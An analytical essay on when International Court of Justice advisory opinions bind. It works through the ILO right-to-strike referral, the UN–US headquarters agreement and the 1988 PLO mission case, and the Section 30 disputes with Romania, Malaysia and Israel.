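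The ILO has always used the advisory procedure for these referrals. The Permanent Court could take requests only from the League of Nations, so the ILO's questions reached it through the League's Council, six of them between 1922 and 1932. Only the last concerned the meaning of a labour convention, namely whether a 1919 ban on night work for women applied to women in supervisory and managerial posts. The Permanent Court answered that it did, but in 1934 the ILO adopted a revised convention that exempted women in responsible management positions.

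Article 37 then went unused for over ninety years, until the dispute over the right to strike. Governments, employers and workers each form a group in the ILO's organs. The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how states apply the conventions they have ratified, has long held that Convention No. 87 on freedom of association protects the right to strike. According to *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers’ group* (2023), a background report by the ILO's secretariat, the employers began to contest this in about 1989. They also denied that the Committee had any authority to interpret conventions. In 2012, for the first time, the dispute stopped another supervisory committee, in which all three groups sit, from doing its work.

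In July 2023 the workers' group asked for a referral to the Court, and thirty-six governments eventually supported it. The employers wanted the annual conference to negotiate a protocol on strikes instead. The Governing Body, which has twenty-eight government members and fourteen each from employers and workers, met in special session on 10 November. Article 37 does not require both sides to agree to a referral, and the Governing Body approved the request by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions, according to CEBRI's *O direito de greve*.

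One participant argued before the International Court of Justice that an answer would decide a live dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court rejected this argument in May 2026. It reasoned that the ILO's members had already made sustained efforts to agree, that no ILO rule required them to exhaust internal procedures first, and that the Governing Body had used an option the ILO Constitution gave it. The Court also refused to speculate about how an opinion would affect relations between governments, employers and workers. Because employers' and workers' organisations were the real opponents in the dispute, the Court invited six of them to make written submissions.

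### Is the right-to-strike opinion binding?

The words "for decision" may create an exception to the general rule that advisory opinions are not legally binding. News reports treated this opinion like any other. The Associated Press (2026) and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike* (2026) both said that advisory opinions are not legally binding but carry significant weight.

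The ILO's employer and worker groups had assumed this before the case began. According to the secretariat, the employers maintained that under Article 37 only the Court could give a binding interpretation of a labour convention. They used this argument against the Committee of Experts, whose interpretations they regarded as mere opinion. The workers thought the ILO's supervisory bodies could interpret conventions, subject to any binding interpretation by the Court. In a copy of the resolution circulated in November 2023, the ILO (2023) emphasised that any referral under Article 37 "is for decision on the question or dispute referred".

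Article 37(2) of the ILO Constitution also supports this view. It allows the ILO to set up a tribunal to interpret conventions quickly, and any relevant judgment or advisory opinion of the Court would bind that tribunal. It would be strange if an opinion bound the ILO's own judges but not the Governing Body that had asked for it.

There are also reasons to doubt that Article 37 makes opinions binding. It lacks the express promise found in Section 30. The drafters did state the effect of a ruling in Article 31, which makes the Court's decision on a formal complaint against a member state "final". Article 37 also has some purpose even if opinions under it are not binding, because it names the Court as the place to take such questions. The judges did not settle the matter when they dealt with the request. They quoted the words "for decision" and then described the purpose of an opinion in the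 usual way, as helping the requesting body carry out its functions. The summary at the head of the opinion lists no finding on binding force.

The opinion probably binds the ILO and its members on the question the Governing Body asked, though no court has confirmed this. "Decision" is an odd word for advice that the recipient may reject. The employers also relied for decades on the Court's exclusive authority, so they would find it hard to call its opinion mere advice.

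Even a binding answer would not settle the whole dispute. The judges said they were not determining the content or scope of the right to strike, or the conditions for exercising it, UN Geneva reported. Yet much of the employers' complaint was about those details. In one publication, the employers said that the Committee of Experts had developed a detailed body of strike law and found restrictions incompatible with the convention in at least 90 per cent of the cases it examined. The Governing Body also left out a second question that the secretariat had identified for the Court, on whether the Committee was acting within its powers. The opinion does help the Committee indirectly, however. *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) highlights the "great weight" that the judges were prepared to give to the ILO's supervisory bodies.

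The matter is now back with the ILO. When the Governing Body requested the opinion, it decided to consider follow-up after receiving it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO to refer dispute over right to strike* (2023). It was due to do so at its November 2026 session. The International Trade Union Confederation wanted the supervisory system to resume its full work on Convention No. 87, including strikes (ITUC 2026). Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) called the opinion a turning point but most likely not the end of the discussion. ILO members could also adopt a separate convention on strikes, as they did on night work in 1934.

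### What the ILC recommends

Since 2022, the ILC has been studying disputes involving international organisations, with August Reinisch as special rapporteur. The result will be non-binding guidelines rather than a treaty.

In his second report, Reinisch called binding opinions a creative way around the rule that only states can be parties before the Court, but he did not think they made up for the lack of real access. He treated them as an indirect form of judicial settlement, and he wanted the ILC to recommend that arbitration and judicial settlement "should be made available and more widely used". That recommendation would have given some support to new binding-opinion clauses, even without mentioning them.

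The ILC's drafting committee weakened the original wording of guideline 5. The May 2024 version recommends making the means of dispute settlement "more widely accessible", including arbitration and judicial settlement "as appropriate". As the committee's chair, Okowa (2024) explained the change in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*. Some members objected that the original wording went against existing practice and the parties' freedom to choose how to settle a dispute. Others saw no reason to rank a court or tribunal above negotiation. Some also feared that readers would take the text as a call for compulsory arbitration.

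This stemmed from a disagreement about why organisations and states so seldom go to court. Reinisch had proposed saying that treaties often fail to provide for arbitration and judicial settlement, and that parties "therefore" use these methods less. The committee deleted the sentence. According to Okowa, most members thought that organisations and states avoided adjudication as a matter of policy, and doubted that wider availability would increase its use. They preferred "accessible" because it also covers obstacles such as cost and lack of capacity.

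These clauses can also affect negotiations that never reach the Court, as may have happened between Italy and the Food and Agriculture Organization, so the small number of opinions does not fully measure their influence.

In May 2026 the drafting committee completed a first-reading text of twelve guidelines, which Fife (2026) presented to the full Commission in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*. The six new guidelines concern private parties, such as contractors, who cannot use binding-opinion clauses. National courts usually cannot help them either, because organisations have immunity, which states are to respect under Guideline 9. Guideline 10 therefore requires organisations to provide other appropriate ways of settling such disputes. It draws on Section 29 of the General Convention, which already obliges the UN to do this for contracts and other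 private-law claims.

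## What role do advisory opinions play in headquarters agreements?

An international organisation depends on its host state for visas, police protection and much else, and a headquarters agreement sets out what that state must provide. Reinisch found that disputes between organisations and states often concern these matters. Under the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States, either side can seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice during an arbitration, but the arbitrators make the final decision. The Court therefore has a smaller role in such disputes than it does under Section 30 of the General Convention.

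### Section 21 of the UN–US agreement

Secretary-General Trygve Lie and the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, signed the headquarters agreement on 26 June 1947, and it came into force that November. The United States had not yet joined the General Convention and did not do so until 1970. The Senate had accepted the Convention with reservations, but the House of Representatives had not approved it before its session ended, according to a United Nations report (1947). Section 30 of the Convention therefore did not bind the host state in 1947, so the headquarters agreement needed its own dispute clause.

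That clause, Section 21, works as follows:

1. The UN and the United States try to settle the dispute by negotiation or by another method they agree on.
2. If they fail, the dispute goes to three arbitrators for "final decision". The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they cannot agree, the President of the International Court of Justice chooses.
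3. During the arbitration, the Secretary-General or the United States may ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on any legal question that has arisen.
4. Until the opinion arrives, both sides must observe an interim decision by the arbitrators.
5. The arbitrators then give their final decision, "having regard to" the Court's opinion.

"Having regard to" is much weaker than "accepted as decisive". Suppose the UN invites a scientist to speak in New York, the United States refuses her a visa, and the Court advises that the agreement entitles her to enter. Under a clause like Section 30, both sides would already have promised to accept that answer. Under Section 21, the arbitrators would have to consider it but could reject it for good reasons. The United States would then have to comply with the arbitrators' decision.

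Arbitration has some advantages over a decisive opinion. Arbitrators decide the whole dispute, including the facts and the remedy. Their interim decision can also protect the UN while it waits, and Section 30 provides nothing similar. Three arbitrators would rarely want to contradict the Court on a point of law, so in a completed arbitration the difference between "having regard to" and "decisive" might be small.

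The main weakness of Section 21 is that the United States can stop the tribunal from being set up by refusing to name the second arbitrator. The President of the Court can choose the third arbitrator if the first two cannot agree on one, but nobody can name the second in place of the United States. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had used the same gap in their peace treaties to prevent the human rights commissions from forming.

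### Other host agreements

UNESCO's 1954 headquarters agreement with France is close to the American model. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and either side can ask UNESCO's General Conference to seek an advisory opinion on a legal question that arises. The arbitrators take the opinion into account in their final decision.

The 2007 agreement between the Netherlands and the International Criminal Court, a separate court in The Hague that tries individuals, relies on arbitration alone to settle disputes. The International Criminal Court has no authority to request advisory opinions. Unlike Section 21, the agreement provides for cases where one side does not appoint its arbitrator in time. The other side can then ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment.

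The UN's 1990 model agreement with states that host peacekeepers combines the two systems. Most disputes between the UN and the host government go to arbitration, but a difference that involves a question of principle about the General Convention goes through the procedure in Section 30 of that convention. The same arrangement would suit a headquarters agreement equally well, because it leaves practical disputes to arbitrators and gives the Court the questions on which many states need the same answer.

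### The dispute over the PLO's mission

The only serious attempt to use Section 21 concerned the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In 1974 the General Assembly invited the PLO to take part in its work as an observer, and the PLO opened a mission on East 65th Street in New York, outside the UN's premises.

The headquarters agreement protected the mission's staff because its negotiators had extended the original draft in 1947 to cover anyone the UN invited on official business. Section 11 forbids American authorities to impede travel to and from the headquarters by these invitees and several other groups. Under Section 12, the protection applies whatever the relations between the United States and the visitor's government, and under Section 13, American immigration law may not interfere with it.

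In May 1987, US senators introduced a bill to make it illegal to run a PLO office anywhere in the United States, "notwithstanding any provision of law to the contrary". The bill also prohibited spending the PLO's money to further the organization's interests. The Reagan administration opposed closing the PLO's mission to the UN. The Secretary of State had already told Senator Bob Dole that the mission's staff were guests of the UN and that the United States had to let them in. Congress nevertheless passed the measure in December as the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987, part of a larger law on the foreign affairs budget. The President signed that law on 22 December, and the Act was due to take effect ninety days later.

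As the International Court of Justice recounted in *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988), the Secretary-General asked the United States for an assurance that the Act would not affect the mission. The United States conceded that closing the mission would breach the headquarters agreement and promised talks with Congress, but gave no assurance. On 14 January 1988 the Secretary-General therefore declared that a dispute existed and invoked Section 21.

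The United States answered that it was "not in a position and not willing" to enter the procedure formally. It maintained that there was no dispute yet because it had not applied the Act. Its officials did talk informally with the UN about the cost, location and languages of a possible arbitration. On 11 February the UN told the State Department whom it had chosen as its arbitrator and urged the United States to choose one too, but it received no answer.

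### What the Assembly asked, and why the answer was not binding

On 2 March 1988 the General Assembly voted 143 to none to request an advisory opinion. The United States did not take part. The Assembly asked whether, given the facts in the Secretary-General's reports, the United States, as a party to the headquarters agreement, was "under an obligation to enter into arbitration in accordance with section 21".

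The Assembly did not ask whether closing the mission would breach the agreement, and the judges said they would leave that question to the arbitrators.

The Assembly requested the opinion under its general power in Article 96 of the Charter, so the answer was an ordinary, non-binding opinion. Section 21 did not apply because it covers legal questions that arise during an arbitration, and there was none. Even an opinion under Section 21 would only have been for the arbitrators to consider. Section 30 of the General Convention did not apply either. The United States was by then a party to that convention, but the question concerned a different treaty.

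On 11 March, after the vote, the United States told the Secretary-General that the Attorney General had to close the mission "irrespective of any obligations" under the headquarters agreement, and that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose". The same day, a Justice Department official announced that the government would not take part in proceedings before an arbitral tribunal or the Court, because the Act had overridden the agreement. On 22 March the department sued in a federal court in New York to close the mission. The Assembly responded the next day by voting 148 to 2 to ask the United States to name its arbitrator.

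Despite the official's remark, the United States sent the Court a written statement. In it, the government promised not to close the mission while the New York case was pending, and argued that arbitration would therefore not be "appropriate or timely". Only the UN spoke at the hearing in April.

### The opinion of 26 April 1988

Section 21 requires the parties to arbitrate if a dispute exists, it concerns the interpretation or application of the agreement, and they have not settled it. The International Court of Justice considered these three conditions in turn.

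The first two were difficult because the United States had never disagreed with the UN about what the agreement meant. US officials had said that closing the mission would be a breach, so it was unclear whether there could be a dispute about a treaty whose meaning both sides agreed on.

The judges answered that a dispute could exist, because a state that acts against another party's claim opposes it even if it offers no legal justification. They relied on a case that the United States itself had brought against Iran over the seizure of US embassy staff in Tehran. The Court had found a dispute about the treaties on diplomats in that case, although Iran had never put forward a rival reading of them. Under a different rule, a government could avoid arbitration by admitting that it was in the wrong.

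A dispute already existed even though the mission was still open, because a decision can cause a dispute before anyone carries it out, even if the government promises to wait for its own courts. The UN did not have to wait for the New York court, because Section 21 was meant to settle disputes without going to national courts first.

The Secretary-General had exhausted the possibilities of negotiating a settlement, given the American attitude. The New York lawsuit was not an agreed method of settlement, because its purpose was to enforce the Act and the UN wanted to take part only as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider that offers a court its views.

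The judges concluded unanimously that the United States had to enter into arbitration. They added that, if its government meant that the Act had also displaced this duty, it was wrong, because international law prevails over domestic law. In support, they cited the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 between the United States and Britain, among others.

The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, voted with the others but was less sure. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1988), he found the Court's essential conclusion "tenable" but thought the question had more than one possible answer.

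The procedure was fast, taking less than eight weeks from the Assembly's request, but the Act had already taken effect on 21 March. The mission stayed open in the meantime only because the United States had promised to wait for the New York court's decision.

### How a New York judge ended the dispute

The United States did not appoint an arbitrator after the opinion, and the arbitration never took place. The dispute ended in the lawsuit that the Justice Department had started.

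On 29 June 1988 Judge Edmund Palmieri of the federal district court in Manhattan ruled that the Anti-Terrorism Act did not apply to the PLO's mission to the UN. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty, but courts assume it has not done so unless its intention is clear. The Act mentioned neither the mission nor the headquarters agreement, so Palmieri read it as leaving the agreement intact. The government decided in August not to appeal, and the mission stayed open.

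Palmieri and the Court in The Hague both noticed that the Act did not mention the mission, but they drew different conclusions. The Court thought that closing the mission was the Act's main purpose, if not its only one. Palmieri required a clear statement from Congress and did not find one.

Palmieri did not enforce the advisory opinion. The PLO's lawyers and the UN had asked him to take account of it, but he held that an American court could not order the government to arbitrate, because the conduct of foreign relations belonged to the executive. The UN obtained the result it wanted from a national court applying national law. The headquarters agreement was central to that result, and the opinion may have made it easier for the government not to appeal. But if Congress had named the mission in the Act, Palmieri would probably have had to close it despite the opinion.

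A decisive opinion would have faced the same obstacle in an American court. But internationally, it would have given the UN a final answer on the mission itself instead of on the duty to arbitrate.

### Disputes over visas

The next dispute came within months, in November 1988, when the United States refused a visa to the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, who was due to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva (JURIST, *EU requests US to reverse visa ban on Palestine officials*) and did not pursue arbitration.

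The legal disagreement about visas goes back to 1947, when Congress approved the headquarters agreement and attached its own interpretation, which emphasised the American right to control the entry of foreigners. The United States has relied on that interpretation to exclude people it regards as a security risk. The UN's Legal Counsel argued in 1988 that the agreement contains no such exception. If it did, the host could cancel any visitor's right of entry by citing security.

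The agreement addresses abuse, as American negotiators had insisted it should from the start, but only narrowly. Under Section 13, the United States can apply its deportation laws to visitors who abuse their privileges through activities outside their official duties. The Secretary of State must first consult the visitor's government or the UN. According to the UN, the United States cannot use this procedure merely because it finds someone unwelcome. The procedure also deals with people already in the country, so it is weak support for refusing a visa in advance.

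Iran has often raised the issue in the Committee on Relations with the Host Country, which the General Assembly set up to deal with such complaints. The Committee's 2020 report records Iran's argument that visa refusals breached both the headquarters agreement and the General Convention. In its *Statement on Report of Committee in Relations with Host Country*, Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN later welcomed a recommendation by the Committee that the Secretary-General consider and take appropriate steps under Section 21.

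In 2023 many delegates praised American progress in issuing visas, while others listed unresolved problems, according to the United Nations' *Taking Up Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Welcome Host Country's Progress Issuing Visas*. But pressure for arbitration continued. According to a committee record (United Nations, 2025), one delegation believed that General Assembly resolution 79/130 had given the Secretary-General a mandate to begin arbitration, and it wanted the UN's lawyers to start preparing.

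On 29 August 2025 the United States announced that it would deny and revoke visas for Palestinian officials due to attend the General Assembly. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about eighty others, but not staff already based in New York, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *US bars Palestinian delegation a dangerous precedent for UN universality*. The State of Palestine (2025) asked the chair of the host country committee to intervene and help obtain the visas quickly.

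On 19 September, the Assembly voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas send a recorded speech (United Nations, 2025). The resolution cited Section 11 of the headquarters agreement, and its draft, *Participation by the State of Palestine during the eightieth session* (UN General Assembly, 2025), expressed regret at the American decision. Unlike in 1988, the Assembly did not request an advisory opinion.

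The 2025 resolution was expressly not a precedent, but the emergency measure it introduced is becoming a standing arrangement. The United States extended its restrictions on 16 September 2026, and the next day the Assembly voted 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video again. It also allowed Palestine to send recorded statements to any high-level UN meeting that its representatives cannot attend, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée générale de l'ONU autorise Mahmoud Abbas à participer au débat général* (2026). A few days later, Iranian state media reported that the United States had refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's delegation, including his communications team, according to Geo News' *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026).

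The Secretary-General does not appear to have named an arbitrator in any of these visa disputes. The UN's Legal Counsel has instead held formal discussions with the American authorities since 2019, according to the Permanent Mission of Cyprus to the UN (2026), whose ambassador chairs the host country committee.

Time is probably part of the reason. A delegation that learns in late August that it has no visas for September cannot wait for a tribunal, and Section 21 allows an interim decision only once a tribunal exists. The states affected by the refusals also cannot start the procedure themselves, because the agreement is between the UN and the United States. The Secretary-General has to bring the claim against the UN's host, which showed in 1988 that it could decline to name an arbitrator.

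### Could the UN use Section 30 instead?

The UN may have another option for delegations from member states, because the General Convention exempts their representatives from immigration restrictions. If the UN treated the refusal of visas to an Iranian delegation as a breach of the Convention, the dispute would fall under Section 30. The General Assembly could then request a decisive advisory opinion, and the United States could not block the procedure by refusing to appoint an arbitrator.

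The United States could reasonably reply that, for headquarters disputes, Section 21 is the alternative method of settlement that Section 30 permits. The UN could answer that the headquarters agreement is, by its own terms, complementary to the Convention, so a state's duties under one do not reduce its duties under the other. The Court would have to decide this before ruling on the visas. The argument would also do little to help Abbas, because the exemption covers representatives of members and Palestine is an observer.

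## What happened when disputes arose under Section 30?

Three disputes between the UN and a member state over the General Convention have led to advisory opinions, but only the one involving Malaysia was clearly decisive. Romania had excluded Section 30 by a reservation, so the UN asked for an ordinary opinion in 1989. Malaysia had made no reservation, and the UN invoked Section 30 against it in 1998. Israel has made no reservation either, but when the General Assembly requested an opinion in December 2024, it noted only that a difference might exist.

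| | Romania | Malaysia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation to Section 30 | Yes | No | No |
| Requesting body | Economic and Social Council | Economic and Social Council | General Assembly |
| Difference with the UN, according to the requesting body | Had arisen | Had arisen "within the meaning of Section 30" | Might have arisen |
| Subject of the question | Whether one provision applied to a UN expert | Whether the same provision applied to another expert, and what Malaysia had to do | Israel's obligations concerning the work of the UN and others in occupied Palestinian territory |
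| Time from request to opinion | Under 7 months | Under 9 months | 10 months |
| Effect | Advisory only | Decisive | Open to argument, probably advisory only |

### Romania and the missing rapporteur

In 1984 the UN Commission on Human Rights elected Dumitru Mazilu, Romania's nominee, to a sub-commission of independent experts on discrimination and minorities. The next year the Sub-Commission asked him for a report on human rights and youth. It expected to discuss the report in August 1987, but neither the report nor Mazilu arrived. Romania's mission in Geneva said he was in hospital after a heart attack, according to the International Court of Justice's opinion in *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989), usually called the *Mazilu* opinion.

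Mazilu gave a different account in his letters. He confirmed that he had been in hospital twice, but wrote that he was willing to travel to Geneva and that the Romanian authorities refused him a permit. He later added that a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report voluntarily, that he had refused, and that he and his family were under strong pressure.

Mazilu's term on the Sub-Commission had ended by then, and his Romanian successor offered to write the report in his place. UN officials replied that only the Sub-Commission or a higher body could change the assignment. When the Sub-Commission met again in August 1988, its telegrams to Mazilu were not delivered, and the UN's information centre in Bucharest could not find him. A Romanian diplomat told the UN that the case was an internal matter between a citizen and his government, and that any investigation in Bucharest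 would be interference.

The Sub-Commission then turned to the General Convention. Section 22 gives "experts performing missions for the United Nations" the immunities they need to work independently. In January 1989 Romania replied that this did not cover rapporteurs, whose work for the UN was only occasional. Romania argued that even if it did, an expert's immunities began when he left on a journey for the UN, and at home they covered at most what he said or wrote for his mission. Romania and the UN now disagreed about what the Convention meant.

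### How the UN avoided Romania's reservation

When Romania joined the Convention in 1956, it declared that it did not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction under Section 30. It would go to the Court only if all parties to a dispute consented in that particular case, and it took the same position on the promise to accept an opinion as decisive.

The UN's lawyers advised the Sub-Commission on this reservation before anyone approached the Court. In May 1989 the Economic and Social Council voted 24 to 8, with 19 abstentions, to request an advisory opinion, its first. The Council used the wording of Section 30 when it concluded that a "difference" had arisen between the UN and Romania, but it relied only on Article 96 of the Charter and did not mention Section 30.

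It also kept the question narrow, asking only whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu, not which immunities he had or whether Romania had violated them. The Secretary-General's representative told the judges that this was a preliminary question and that answering it would not resolve every disagreement between the UN and Romania.

Romania objected that the UN could not request an opinion on their dispute without Romania's consent. It also argued that a state joining the Convention accepts the duties together with a particular way of settling disputes about them. If the UN could take a dispute to the Court by another route, it would, in Romania's view, separate the duties from the dispute clause and so change what Romania had agreed to.

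The International Court of Justice rejected both objections. It held that the principle from the *Peace Treaties* case, that a non-binding opinion does not need a state's consent, also applied when the disagreement was between a state and the UN. Section 30 is a mechanism for settling disputes, so it operates "on a different plane" from Article 96. Romania's reservation limited only that mechanism, not the UN's right to seek advice under the Charter. The request also did not change Romania's obligations, since the answer would not oblige Romania to do anything new.

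The judges then considered whether to use their discretion to decline to answer. Under the *Western Sahara* test, they had to decide whether answering would get around the principle that a state need not submit its disputes to a court without its consent. They thought it would not, because the Council had asked about the applicability of the Convention to Mazilu, which they considered separate from the dispute about its application in his case.

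This distinction is weak, because Romania's main legal defence was that the Convention did not cover Mazilu at home, and Romania had little left to argue once the Court rejected that defence. A stronger reason for the Court to answer is that Romania had used its reservation to avoid being bound, and the opinion did not bind it, so the government remained legally free to disregard the result.

The Council had not invoked Section 30, so the Court did not decide whether Romania's reservation would have blocked a request under that section altogether or only deprived the opinion of its decisive effect. The answer may not matter much in practice, because a UN organ can always ask under Article 96 instead, as the Council did, and in either case the state does not have to accept the opinion.

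### The answer on Mazilu

On 15 December 1989 the judges held unanimously that Section 22 applied to Mazilu. The Convention does not define an expert on mission, so the judges looked at its purpose, which is to let the UN give tasks to people who are not its officials and to protect their independence. The word "mission" once implied a journey but now covers any task entrusted to someone, so an expert who never leaves home has the same protection.

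An expert can also rely on the Convention's immunities against his own government. Several states had made reservations to keep their own nationals from claiming these immunities, and the judges inferred that without such a reservation they apply in the expert's own country. The judges declined to assess Mazilu's health. The UN was entitled to decide whether to keep him as rapporteur, and it had kept him.

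Mazilu had meanwhile managed to write his report and send it to Geneva in instalments through various channels. The UN circulated it in July 1989, while the case was pending. Romania called it a "so-called report" and maintained that since his illness he had lacked the intellectual capacity to write one.

The case reveals almost nothing about compliance, because a revolution overthrew the Romanian government a week after the opinion.

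### The lawsuits in Malaysia

The second dispute also concerned a UN expert at odds with his own country. In 1994 the Commission on Human Rights appointed Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, as its special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 a British magazine, *International Commercial Litigation*, quoted him in an article called "Malaysian Justice on Trial". He told the magazine that one case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", though he stressed that he had not finished investigating it.

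Two companies sued him for defamation in December 1996, each claiming 30 million ringgit (about US$12 million). Three more lawsuits over the same article followed in 1997, the largest for 100 million ringgit.

The UN held that Cumaraswamy had given the interview as its rapporteur and was therefore immune. In March 1997 Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a note saying so, and the UN asked the government to inform the Malaysian courts. The foreign minister instead filed a certificate telling the court that Cumaraswamy had immunity "only" for words spoken in the course of his mission. He did not mention that the Secretary-General had already found that the interview met this condition. UN lawyers had called a draft of the certificate inadequate, but the minister refused to change it.

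The minister's certificate left the decision to the judge. In June 1997 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur refused to stop the first case. The judge treated the Secretary-General's note as an opinion that did not bind her, and described the certificate as little more than a "bland statement" that left room for interpretation. She ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs and file a defence. His appeals failed. In February 1998 the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest, reasoned that he was not a sovereign or a full diplomat but "an unpaid, part-time provider of information".

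By the summer of 1998 he faced 860,000 ringgit (about US$215,000) in bills of costs from the two appeal courts, although no court had yet tried the defamation claims.

### From disagreement to request

The UN first raised Section 30 in July 1997, soon after the High Court's ruling. The UN's Legal Counsel asked the government to take over Cumaraswamy's defence and cover his costs, and warned that a refusal might amount to a difference under the clause. In November the Secretary-General repeated the warning to the prime minister.

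He then sent a Canadian lawyer, Yves Fortier, to Kuala Lumpur to arrange a joint request to the Court. Malaysia replied that it would rather settle. Malaysia had the lawsuits suspended until September 1998, and the UN drafted a settlement agreement, but the two sides never concluded it. After a second visit in July 1998, Fortier reported that Malaysia would neither settle nor join in a request.

Unlike Romania, Malaysia did not resist the procedure. It had joined the Convention in 1957 without a reservation. According to the Secretary-General, Malaysia acknowledged the UN's right to go to the Court through the Economic and Social Council and told Fortier that the UN should do so.

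### Who decides what the Court must answer?

The Secretary-General wanted a ruling on his own powers and proposed two questions. The first was whether he alone had the authority, subject only to Section 30, to determine that an expert had spoken in the course of a mission. The second was whether, once he had made that determination, a government had to give effect to the expert's immunity in its courts and, if it failed, pay the resulting costs and damages. Affirmative answers would have settled both questions for every UN expert in every country that had joined the Convention.

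The Council adopted without a vote a more specific text that dropped the issue of exclusive authority. In it, the Council asked whether Section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy in the circumstances the Secretary-General had described, and what Malaysia's legal obligations were "in this case".

At the Court, Malaysia tried to restore the original question. It argued that the two sides differed only over whether the Secretary-General had exclusive authority, and that the Council's only role was to put that difference before the judges, so it could not substitute another question. The original question would have suited Malaysia because the Court could have denied that the Secretary-General had exclusive authority without ruling on the interview or the government's conduct.

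The International Court of Justice replied that the Council, not the Secretary-General or a member state, formulates the Council's question. It also noted that nobody had contested the wording when the Council adopted it.

Malaysia's argument still has some merit in other cases. Section 30 covers only legal questions "involved" in a difference. If a requesting body added a question that the two sides had never disagreed about, the state could reasonably argue that it had not promised to accept the answer. That objection did not apply in 1998, because the UN and Malaysia had argued about Cumaraswamy's immunity for more than two years.

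Malaysia also relied on the distinction the Court had drawn in Romania's case. Its Solicitor General argued that the Council's word "applicability" covered only whether Section 22 could apply to someone in Cumaraswamy's position, not whether the Secretary-General had been right about this interview. The judges disagreed, because the Council had told them to take the facts into account. The first part of the question was worded almost the same way in both requests, but in Malaysia's case the reference to the facts and the second part, on Malaysia's obligations, let the Court go much further than it had in 1989.

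### What the Court decided

The Court gave its opinion on 29 April 1999 and voted on each point separately.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| Section 22 applied to Cumaraswamy | 14–1 |
| He was immune from every kind of legal process for his words in the interview | 14–1 |
| The government should have told the courts about the Secretary-General's finding | 13–2 |
| The courts should have decided the immunity question promptly, before anything else | 14–1 |
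| Cumaraswamy must not bear any costs that the Malaysian courts imposed on him | 15–0 |
| The government must pass the opinion to the courts | 13–2 |

Judge Koroma voted against every finding except the one on costs. Judge Oda joined him on the two findings about what the government had to tell the courts.

The judges held that the Secretary-General's finding creates a presumption, which national courts must give the greatest weight and can set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". This was less than the exclusive authority he had sought.

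The judges thought the Secretary-General was right that Cumaraswamy had spoken in his role as a UN rapporteur. The magazine had identified him several times by his UN title, and it was standard practice for rapporteurs to speak to the press. The Commission on Human Rights had also extended his mandate in 1997, after he had told it about the article and the first lawsuits. The judges did not consider whether his remarks were fair.

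Malaysia argued that it was too early to discuss its obligations, because the Convention required it to reach a certain result and its courts had not yet given a final decision on immunity. The judges answered that the difference began when the government failed to pass on the Secretary-General's finding, so they could assess its conduct from that moment. The Malaysian courts were also at fault. Immunity from legal process protects a person from having to defend a case at all, so postponing the issue until trial defeats much of its purpose. Although the courts were independent of the government, Malaysia was still responsible for their conduct under international law.

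The judges left open the possibility that the companies had a claim. They pointed out that the UN itself may have to pay for damage its agents cause. Such claims must go through the UN's own procedures under Section 29, not through national courts.

### What Malaysia did next

Malaysia had told the judges that hearings were on hold and that the claimants would join in asking for further postponements until the Court had answered. Reinisch noted that the claimants withdrew the last lawsuit only in 2001.

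The withdrawal is consistent with compliance, but it is weaker evidence than a ruling would be. Private claimants can drop a case because they expect to lose, have settled or have run out of patience, and any of these can happen without the government or the courts following the opinion. Still, the UN had wanted from the beginning to spare Cumaraswamy the huge damages that the claimants demanded, and he never had to pay them.

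The delay was a serious drawback, however. The last lawsuit ended more than five years after the interview, and for much of that time Cumaraswamy had to defend himself against claims from which he was immune. Most of the delay came before the case reached the Court. The UN first asserted his immunity in December 1995, but the Council did not request an opinion until August 1998. The judges then answered in less than nine months.

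### Israel and UNRWA

In Israel's case, the disagreement concerned a whole UN agency, UNRWA. The General Assembly created UNRWA in 1949, and it runs schools, clinics and relief programmes for Palestine refugees. Israel accused some of its staff of taking part in the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and said the agency was no longer neutral. On 28 October 2024, the Israeli parliament passed two laws to end UNRWA's operations, and the laws took effect three months later.

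On the day of the vote, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the President of the General Assembly, cautiously echoing the wording of Section 30. According to the Assembly's paraphrase, he suggested that "a situation may exist in which a difference has arisen" between the UN and Israel over matters including the interpretation or application of the Convention. He added that he would be grateful for the Assembly's guidance.

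The Assembly responded with resolution 79/232 of 19 December 2024, which the International Court of Justice reproduced in *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025). In the preamble, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's remark about a possible difference, but did not say whether it agreed with him. It also recorded that Israel is a party to the Convention. It made the request "in accordance with Article 96" and did not cite Section 30 in the request.

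The question was also far broader than those about Mazilu and Cumaraswamy. The Assembly asked about all of Israel's obligations, as an occupying power and as a UN member, concerning the presence and activities of the UN, other organisations and other states in the Palestinian territory. The law on UN immunities was only one of several bodies of law the Assembly wanted the Court to consider.

### What the 2025 opinion says about Section 30

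According to the summary of the opinion by the International Court of Justice, Israel joined the Convention on 21 September 1949 "without making any declaration or reservation". The UN could therefore have invoked Section 30 against Israel, as it had against Malaysia. But the judges based the Court's jurisdiction on the General Assembly's ordinary power to ask about any legal question.

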